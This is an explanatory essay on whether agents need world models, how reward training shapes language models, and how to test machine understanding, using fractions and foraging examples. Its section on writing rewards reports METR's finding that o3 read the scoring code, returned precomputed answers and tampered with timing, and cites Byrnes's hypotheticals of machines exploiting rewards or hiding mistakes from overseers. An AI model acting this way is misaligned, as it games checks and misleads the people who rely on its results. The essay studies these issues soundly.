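Suppose an agent is half as successful as the best possible agent at goals of 101 steps. If an action has a particular result half the time, the observer can recover that probability to within 0.1. For a result that happens once in a thousand times, the error could be about 0.006, six times the true probability, so the agent may not know about that result at all. In a simulated world with 20 situations and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that completely failed at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

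Agents that pursue only the immediate result don't need such a model. A robot trying to catch a pebble on its next cast only has to know which of two nets is more likely to succeed. It will choose the same net whether the chances of success are 0.7 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities themselves.

An agent can also pursue many goals in an unchanging world with less causal knowledge than it would need in a changing one. Suppose a sailor can see both a barometer and the state of the air but can't touch the dial. For any goal that depends on the weather, the sailor only needs to know how the two are correlated and what tends to follow them. Whether the air moves the dial or the dial moves the air would matter only if someone else might fix the dial in place.

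The 2025 proof covers only agents that can see their whole situation, which people almost never can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can see only part of their situation.

### What a recovered model shows about the agent

An observer can recover a model from an agent's choices even if the agent doesn't consult one. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model, and they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous printed table listing the right action for every goal and every history would encode the same model as an agent that imagined the results of its actions before choosing. To distinguish the two, an observer would have to look inside the agent or change one of its parts, as with the two adding machines that gave the same sums.

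The agent may also be unable to use the information for anything else. A physicist could learn something about balance from how cyclists steer into a turn, although most cyclists can't correctly describe how they steer.

The observer also has to know the agent's goal and that the agent is reasonably good at pursuing it. This method infers the world from behaviour and a known goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning takes the world as known and infers the goal from behaviour. An observer often knows neither a person's goal nor how well they choose, as with the man who walks past the bakery every morning. The theorems therefore don't give psychologists a way to infer a person's world model from ordinary behaviour.

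Even so, the result is stronger than a description of the agent as an optimiser. We can describe an agent that acts at random as having some beliefs and maximising some utility, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real world. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities, at least approximately. An agent can't reliably act on these across many goals by accident, so the information must have come from its design or its experience.

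### Models that keep only what pays

An agent with limited memory has a reason not to model the world accurately. A planning agent uses its model to calculate the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they give the same result for every policy and every value function that the agent will use. If one of them is much simpler, the agent can save memory by using it without making its planning any worse.

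Suppose a path is hard to follow in fog and leads to a stream half the time and a clearing the other half. A forager looking for mushrooms values each place at 4. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way, the path is worth 0.9 × 4, or 3.6. If she believed it always led to the clearing, she would still calculate 3.6, and she would have one fewer place to remember. Her model would be wrong about where the path goes, but it would work just as well for deciding whether to take it.

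Grimm and colleagues tested this in several small simulated tasks, such as finding a way through four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. When the agents had room only for a simple model, those that learned to get values right generally got more reward than those that learned to predict every next situation. Singh and Silver, who worked on this study, also wrote "Reward is enough". The two papers are consistent, because an agent that aims to maximise reward should use its limited memory for whatever affects reward. A good maximiser may therefore deliberately leave out knowledge that a person who understood the forest would have.

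The forager's simple model stops working when she gets thirsty. If the stream is now worth 10 and the clearing 0, the path is worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, but her model gives it a value of 0. To serve both purposes, the model has to include the stream. Grimm and colleagues prove that each further policy or set of values can reduce the number of adequate models but never increase it, and that enough of them leave only the true model. In a world with 20 situations and 5 actions, 20 sufficiently different sets of values would be enough when combined with policies that together cover every action. Like the result of Richens and colleagues, theirs leaves much more room for a false model when the agent has one narrow purpose than when it has many.

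### Does fitness beat truth?

The psychologist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution has given people useful perceptions rather than accurate ones. He compares perception to a computer's desktop, where two files appear in the same folder although they may be far apart on the disk. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, which he wrote with Prakash, Stephens and others, supports this view with a theorem and an example.

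In the example, a creature has to choose between two foods by some sensory signal, which could be their smell. There are three kinds of food, worth 20, 4 and 3. Given how common each kind is and how it tends to smell, the probabilities are:

| Smell | Worth 20 | Worth 4 | Worth 3 | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/13 | 9/13 | 3/13 | 5 |
| Second | 3/15 | 3/15 | 9/15 | 6.6 |

A "truth" creature judges which food each smell most likely comes from. It takes the first smell to mean the food worth 4 and the second to mean the food worth 3, so it chooses the first and gets 5 on average. A "fitness-only" creature ignores which food is there, chooses the smell with the higher average worth, and gets 6.6. Over many generations, the fitness-only creature would drive the truth creature to extinction. Prakash and colleagues argue that the fitness-only strategy never does worse and that,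 when a creature has many possible perceptions, it almost always does better.

The comparison is unfair to the "truth" creature, which acts only on its single best guess and ignores the one in five chance that the second smell means the best food. The "fitness-only" creature averages over all the foods that might be there, so its calculation uses more information about the world. The example shows that it is unwise to treat a probable guess as certain, but not that a creature does better by knowing less.

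Prakash and colleagues consider the objection that an animal's needs change. They reply that both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment, so the fitness-only strategy still wins. But to recalculate the averages after its needs change, an animal has to know which foods each smell might indicate. If it had stored only the averages, 5 and 6.6, and an illness then made the richest food dangerous, it would go on choosing the second smell.

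### A frog with two needs

Earlier simulations, in which simple creatures evolved ways of grouping what they perceived, also support Hoffman's view. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty, so if the frog can have only two perceptions, it does best to see very fresh and very salty pools as alike.

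But the frog may also eat fly larvae that live in fresh water. Suppose there are eleven levels of salt and that, from freshest to saltiest, the eggs are worth 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, while larvae are worth 20 at each of the five freshest levels and nothing at the others. The frog has two perceptions, represented by the colours below, and looks for a pool of whichever colour is better for its present purpose.

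| What the frog sees | Eggs, average worth | Larvae, average worth | Total from the better colour each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 4–8 green, the rest red | Green 17.6, red 4 | Green 8, red 10 | 27.6 |
| Levels 1–5 red, levels 6–11 green | Green 11, red 9.2 | Green 0, red 20 | 31 |

The frog should group the freshest and saltiest water together if only its eggs matter, but it does better with colours that follow the real order from fresh to salty if its larvae matter too.

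Berke and colleagues ran simulations with eleven levels of a resource, two colours, and populations of 1,000 creatures that evolved for 1,500 generations. When the creatures had only one task, perceptions that preserved the real order became the most common in 8 per cent of the runs. The figure was 12 per cent with 5 tasks and 97 per cent with 2,000. Fewer tasks were needed if they were different enough. In separate runs with two tasks, accurate perceptions became the most common 91 per cent of the time when the payoffs overlapped by about half, and every time when they hardly overlapped.

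These results depend on perception staying the same when goals change. If the frog saw salt one way when it wanted to lay eggs and another way when it was hungry, it could keep a separate useful fiction for each purpose. Berke and colleagues think human perception doesn't work like this. People who know that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are the same length still see one as longer, so what they know or want doesn't seem to change what they see. But they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about this. Keeping a separate fiction for each purpose also becomes less practical as purposes multiply, and it doesn't help with a purpose the creature has never had before.

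The standard for accuracy is also modest here. A creature meets it if one colour covers all the lower levels and the other covers all the higher ones, so it could perceive accurately without knowing what salt is or why it kills eggs. Berke and colleagues therefore give a good answer to the claim that evolution favours false perceptions, but they don't show that it favours understanding.

### When understanding is worth its price

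These results imply that an agent with one narrow reward in a stable setting can often do as well with a shortcut as with understanding, and sometimes better, because the shortcut uses fewer resources. As the agent's goals multiply and its surroundings change, fewer shortcuts work, and an agent that keeps doing well must have something closer to a world model. If the changes include interventions on causes, the model has to be causal.

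Silver and colleagues can reply that a single reward is enough to create many goals. To collect pebbles for long enough, an agent may have to repair boats, hire people and negotiate with the owners of beaches. That seems right, so the number of different things an agent has to bring about matters more than the number of rewards. But even this agent has no reason to learn why the Moon raises the tides if its tide tables are always correct.

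The pressure can also be too weak to make an agent give up reward to learn what it needs to know. Suppose neither the skin nor the spots can be removed from a red mushroom, and the forager in the original forest thinks the poison is equally likely to be in either. She finds a red mushroom without spots and could learn where the poison is by eating it. She gets +2 if the poison is in the spots and −10 if it is in the skin, so on average she would lose 4. As long as all the other red mushrooms have spots, knowing the answer would not increase her later reward, because she has to avoid them either way and averages +1. A forager who wanted only to maximise this reward would therefore never eat the spotless mushroom.

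Now suppose she expects half of the red mushrooms to lose their spots. If she doesn't know where the poison is, her best rule is still to avoid red, which averages +1. If she knows the poison is in the spots, she can also eat the spotless red mushrooms and average +1.5. The experiment has an even chance of giving her this extra 0.5, so it raises her expected reward by 0.25 for each mushroom she later finds. After 16 mushrooms, this offsets the reward she gives up to run the experiment.

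She can make this calculation only if she foresees the change. A forager who was simply curious about the spots might have run the experiment years earlier, even though her reward from mushrooms didn't justify what she would have given up to run it.

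## Teaching machines to understand

Someone who trains a machine can choose its reward, its experience and the way it learns, whereas a forager has to deal with the forest as it is. The reward determines what counts as success, but it does not determine what the machine will represent, how it will learn, or what it will do in new situations.

Suppose a teacher wants a machine to simplify fractions and gives it a reward of 1 for each right answer. The sound method for 16/64 is to divide the top and bottom by 16, which gives 1/4, but crossing out the two 6s also gives 1/4. Crossing out the shared digit also works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. If the teacher sets only these four exercises, both methods earn every reward, just as avoiding red mushrooms and avoiding spotted ones did. The methods give different answers for 12/24, where crossing out the 2s gives 1/4 but the right answer is 1/2.

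### Fractions by prediction, by reward and by both

Developers usually start a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, with prediction. The model learns to predict each next piece of a huge amount of text, a stage that developers call pretraining. Suppose that after "1/2 + 1/3 =" the model gives a probability of 0.5 to 2/5, which comes from adding the tops and adding the bottoms, and only 0.2 to 5/6. The text continues with 5/6. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text:

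error = −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.61

Training adjusts the model so that 5/6 becomes more probable. At a probability of 0.8, the error would be only 0.22. Unlike a reward signal, the text supplies the right answer even if the model would never have written it.

However, the model learns what people write, and people make mistakes. If a tenth of the people who write out this sum answer 2/5, a perfect predictor will give 2/5 a probability of 0.1. In lecture slides, Sutton also treats knowing as predicting, but he means predicting experience. A machine that cut up pies and predicted how much was left would not learn to predict 2/5.

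A machine that learns only by reward writes an answer and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Until it gets an answer right, it has no reward to learn from. If it starts by typing three characters at random from the ten digits and a slash, it will write 5/6 about once in 1,331 attempts. An answer with five characters, such as 17/24, would take about 161,000 attempts.

Developers therefore often combine the two. Pretraining makes right answers common enough to reward, and reward then makes them more common. When a program can check the answers, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one widespread method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest:

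advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four attempts is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the right one. If all four fail, every advantage is 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve.

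### Whether reward adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably. One way to find out is to let the model attempt each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model faces an easy sum and a hard problem about fractions:

| Model | Easy sum, each attempt | Hard problem, each attempt | Average solved in 1 attempt | Average solved in 256 attempts |
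|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as successful at the first attempt, but it has lost the hard problem altogether.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Reward-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the original version of a large model solved about 9 per cent more than the trained version in 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the original models could already produce the reasoning credited to reward training. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's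 solutions did extend what it could solve.

A model with many attempts may get some answers right by luck. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand on 25 school-level problems that the original model solved, but in less than 5 per cent of attempts. For 24 of them, it had produced at least one sound solution. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) still think lucky answers explain the crossover. When they counted an attempt only if the reasoning was also correct, the reward-trained model they tested stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But another, fairly small language model judged the reasoning, with some checks by hand.

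Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers makes correct reasoning more common, as long as correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to give the right answer. Suppose a model reasons correctly in half of its attempts and gets 90 per cent of those right, but only 10 per cent of the others. The average advantage is then +0.8 for correct reasoning and −0.8 for incorrect reasoning. But the condition fails when the task is to simplify 16/64. Crossing out the 6s always gives the right answer, whereas a model that divides properly may sometimes make a mistake, so rewarding right answers would make crossing out more common.

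Results from 2026 mostly support Yue and colleagues about released models. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 reward-trained models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics problems with a limit on the length of each solution. When the limit was tight, most of the change came from how often the models finished within it. When the original model had enough room, the trained one gained mainly by being right more often on problems that both could solve. Problems that only the trained model solved, minus those that only the original solved, added at most 2.1 percentage points on any set. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only trained models had solved, and just 3.5 per cent of these successes held up. *What Broke & Why* reports the crossover again in a 2026 experiment with only 30 problems, where the trained model did 2.1 points better than the original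 on the first attempt but worse at 64 attempts.

A few word choices seem to account for much of the gain from training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let the original model write its own solutions but replaced its next word, or part of a word, with the trained model's first choice wherever the two differed. They replaced about 4 per cent of the text. On 120 competition problems, success at the first attempt rose from 10.0 to 18.4 per cent, close to the trained model's 19.3. Making the original model begin with "Alright" was alone enough to raise its success to 13.2 per cent. The combined system also kept much of the original's variety, and with 256 attempts it solved more problems than the trained model, 67.5 per cent against 61.4. These small changes can have large effects because each one alters everything the model writes afterwards.

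### Building new methods from old pieces

Nobody knows exactly what the pretraining data for the models in these experiments contained. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled the pretraining data by training a small model from scratch on a letter puzzle. The rules might allow it to replace "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a", so that "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model learned single steps like these in pretraining. It then received a reward for reaching the right final letter. Many of the problems had step-by-step solutions that were too long for the space allowed.

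With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems and none of the hardest 32. After reward training, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had started to combine steps, going from "bae" straight to "a". It also reused these shortcuts in later problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with training the model to copy its own successful attempts, from which it also learned any invalid steps they contained. Reward training compared successes with failures on the same problem, so it tended to remove steps that were more common in the failures.

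Reward training failed to produce the same shortcuts when the pretraining examples contained as many simplifying steps but fewer consecutive ones. Similarly, a pupil might have to practise finding a common denominator, converting the fractions and adding them as one sequence before they can go straight from a/b + c/d to (ad + bc)/bd.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with a pretrained language model and circuits made of logical operations. Within 16 attempts, the reward-trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits whose step-by-step solutions exceeded the length limit, while the model it started from rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also correctly simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X in 7 of 9 circuits, which works because the part in brackets is always false. Training had neither demonstrated nor required this shortcut, although it resembled two that the model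 had needed. This is real transfer, but on few cases. The problems were hard because of the length limit, so the original model might have solved them in small steps if the limit had been longer. Part of the gain may therefore be what Yang would count as finishing in time.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar dependence on earlier learning. They pretrained small models on invented arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations let the models solve harder problems than before, even when the comparison allowed 128 attempts. On problems within the original range, reward training only made the first attempt more reliable. They also tested whether a skill would carry over to a different setting, such as from problems about animals in a zoo to problems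 about teachers in a school. After reward training, it did so if the second setting had made up at least 1 per cent of pretraining, but not if it had made up 0.1 per cent or none.

A teacher can supply reasoning that a model lacks. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found the problems at the limit of a model's ability, trained it on about 20 worked solutions from a teacher model, and then resumed reward training. This raised the share of problems that the models solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the worked solutions contributed some of the new reasoning, the result is stronger evidence for combining instruction with reward than for reward alone.

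All this suggests that reward can teach a model a new method if the model already has the component skills and sometimes combines them by chance. A model that has never answered 5/6 will not start doing so just because that answer would have earned a point.

### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that machines should rely far less on human examples. Training on human text has made language models very general, but they think it also limits how capable the models can become. If an expert judges a cake recipe by reading it, a machine can't discover a good recipe that the expert underrates, but it can if people eat the cake and report whether it was tasty. They call the second kind of reward "grounded" because it measures the result of the machine's action. They add that a machine that had learned only from human thought from 5,000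 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and would need experiments to do better.

Silver and Sutton propose machines that would learn continuously over months or years, as animals do, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. These machines would also build world models, and Silver and Sutton expect understanding to come from acting in the world and finding out what happens. At a 2025 talk in Heidelberg, Silver said that giving a machine human knowledge leaves open the question of how it can learn for itself to solve problems (Physics World, 2025).

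Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs. This is a clear case of reward training going well beyond the human examples it started from.

AlphaZero learned chess from wins and losses, without studying human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined its neural network and found that this training had produced many correspondences with concepts that human players use.

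Reward maximisation may also have led AlphaZero to ideas that people didn't have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compared the moves AlphaZero planned with the ones it considered and rejected. They searched its internal activity for possible concepts, which were patterns that were stronger along the planned moves, or consistently weaker if the plan was to avoid something. They kept only those that they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero through examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent. Finally, they removed patterns that could be explained just as well using human games.

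Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles that illustrated some of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
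| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. The pawn move weakens the black king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

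Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general. The experiment can't rule this out because no grandmaster studied other AlphaZero positions for comparison, although players at this level already look for strange moves. The result is still good evidence that reward training produced knowledge that people could use. But chess is an unusually favourable case for reward training, because a machine can easily play millions of games and the rules make it clear who has won.

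### Writing the reward down

Most things people want from a machine are harder to define than a win at chess. Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that would turn a user's goal into a reward. For "help me learn Spanish", the network might base the reward on the user's exam results. If the user was dissatisfied, their feedback would adjust the reward.

Steven Byrnes objects in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that this leaves the hardest part unspecified. He challenges anyone who wants a machine to support human well-being to write down its reward function, and says he will then show how a machine could exploit it. If human feedback is part of the reward, for instance, a powerful machine could get good feedback by kidnapping people's families. A machine rewarded for a pupil's marks in fractions might obtain the exam paper and drill the pupil in the answers.

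Byrnes imagines a future machine with two learning processes. One improves its picture of the world, and the other brings its desires closer to whatever the reward function favours. The longer both run, the better its desires fit the function, including the parts that its designers got wrong. This could happen even if the machine doesn't aim at reward in Turner's sense, since it might simply want high marks. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution. Designers could stop the second process early, but he thinks the machine might then extend its unfinished desires to new situations in ways nobody intended.

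Silver and Sutton anticipate part of the objection. They suggest that a machine could change its reward when people show concern, long before it does serious harm, though they accept that this gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment". This seems a reasonable answer for mistakes that people can see, but it is less convincing for a machine that can hide its mistakes or influence how people react, because it could then exploit the signs of concern too.

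AI models already exploit the way they are scored. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes asking OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster. In one run, o3 found the right answer where the scoring program had already calculated it, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing. On one group of research tasks, where it could see the scoring code, o3 did something like this in about 30 per cent of its runs. On a larger group of tasks, the figure was below 1 per cent. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted such behaviour, and it answered no every time. The model could evidently tell what the user wanted, so understanding the request better would not have solved the problem.

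One remedy is to reward the steps as well as the answer. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that this made their models exploit the reward less and reason more accurately. A teacher could use it to stop a machine from crossing out the 6s in 16/64. But someone then has to know which steps are right, which brings back the human judgement that Silver and Sutton wanted to get beyond. Formal mathematics largely avoids this problem, because a proof checker can reject a bad step in a proof that nobody has seen before.

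### Success without understanding

A model can also predict accurately without learning the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated planets until it predicted their orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force depends on the masses of the two bodies and falls with the square of the distance between them. The model's forces were badly wrong. An equation fitted to them made no physical sense, and fitting to a different sample of solar systems gave a different equation.

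The model didn't need Newton's law for its task, because planets in a stable system repeat their orbits and rules of thumb for different kinds of orbit could work well. The world-model theorems allow for this, since many inaccurate models can be good enough for a narrow task. But if someone doubled the mass of a star, the rules of thumb would probably fail, while a student who knew the law could work out the new orbits.

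Language models have shown a different gap, between explaining an idea and using it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. One model explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't. A person who can explain the scheme that well would hardly ever make this mistake, so a correct definition is good evidence that a person understands a concept, but not that these models do.

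The models in that test date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current models. The age of the orbit experiment matters less, because Vafa and colleagues trained the main model themselves to show that a model can predict accurately without grasping the law.

Current models can do more than recite definitions. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project, about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check. To solve an open problem, a system has to use ideas without an answer to copy, so these results are strong evidence of mathematical understanding in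 the sense of being able to answer new questions. They are not evidence for reward training in particular without an account of how OpenAI trained the model. AlphaProof is better evidence on that point, because Silver and Sutton describe where its 100 million proofs came from.

### Giving a machine theories to start from

Another approach is to give the machine some understanding at the start. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2017) argues that machines should begin with something like an infant's ideas about objects and other people, and should learn by building causal models. One of its examples is Frostbite, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. People did far better after about two hours of play than a reward learner did after about 924. They could also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible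 score.

The difference in experience has since narrowed. In 2021 a reward learner called EfficientZero, which learns a model of each game and plans with it, achieved a median score above the human benchmark across 26 games after two hours on each. But it still learned each game only to maximise one fixed score. In the same year Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described a system closer to what Lake and colleagues wanted, which began with general ideas about objects, goals and contact, worked out the rules of each game, and learned 90 simple games about as quickly as people did. TheoryCoder, which Zergham Ahmed and colleagues described in 2025, uses a language model to write its theory of a game as a computer program and plans with it. A learner that has the rules in this form can pursue a new goal without relearning the game.

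Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, propose that a machine should organise its knowledge for problems it hasn't met yet. They apply empowerment, the measure that Gopnik uses for children, to the machine's own store of methods. A store scores well if the machine can change it in many different ways with predictable results. For a machine that learns melodies, they estimate that a store with separate routines for moving up and down in pitch scores about 2.6 bits, while one with a general routine for moving in either direction and another for repeating scores about 4.2. A powerful melody generator has more variety, at 4.4, but its changes are hard to control, so they subtract 0.75, which leaves about 3.6. With fractions, the same reasoning would favour a general routine for finding common denominators over one routine for halves and thirds and another for quarters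 and fifths.

The machine still relies on reward, but Zhou and colleagues have changed what it is rewarded for. The part that manages the store maximises a number, and the part that carries out tasks earns outside rewards. The scores are rough estimates for an imagined machine, and they depend on which changes the designer allows and how different two stores have to be to count as distinct.

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping knowledge outside the machine altogether. Most of what a model learns is in its internal numbers, where nobody can read it or pass it directly to a different model. Machines would instead contribute to a shared record in which each entry states its content, the conditions under which it holds, its source and how well it has stood up to testing. An entry for crossing out shared digits would list 16/64 and the other three fractions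 as evidence and 12/24 as an exception, so that the next machine would not have to repeat the mistake.

Gao and colleagues expect combining and revising the entries to be the hardest part, and they acknowledge that the format doesn't guarantee that an entry stays accurate. Even if the entries stayed accurate, a machine could retrieve one about common denominators and still use it badly, like the models that defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to rhyme.

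### What a teacher should test

A teacher who wants to know whether a machine understands fractions should test it on problems where a likely shortcut would fail. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, so more exercises like that would only confirm that the shortcut works. A fraction such as 12/24 would expose it, because crossing out the 2s gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. The teacher can also ask how changing a fraction affects its value. A machine that has learned only to simplify may not be able to say that doubling the bottom of 3/4 halves its value.

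The teacher can also ask the machine for an explanation, but should judge it by what someone can do with it. One group of pupils could study the explanation while a similar group spent the same time on ordinary worked examples, and then both could try unfamiliar problems. If the first group did better, the explanation contained something useful. Schut and colleagues made nearly this comparison when their pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero, and making it with the grandmasters too would have strengthened that part of their work. The teacher should also check that the machine acts on its own explanation, because it may explain common denominators well to pupils and then ignore that explanation in its next sum.

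For transfer, the problem should have the same structure in a different setting. If one tap fills a bath in 2 hours and another in 3, together they fill 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/6, of it in an hour, and the whole bath in 72 minutes. But this is an old textbook problem, and it probably appears many times in a language model's training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that even a setting that makes up 1 per cent of pretraining can make a large difference. Invented material is safer when the teacher doesn't know what the training data contains. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave logical operations meaningless names for this reason, much as Berko gave children the word "wug".

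The teacher should also keep some of these tests out of the reward. If 12/24 becomes one of the rewarded exercises, a machine can earn full marks by crossing out shared digits everywhere except in 12/24. The teacher will then need a fraction the machine hasn't seen, such as 13/39, to find out whether it is still crossing out digits.
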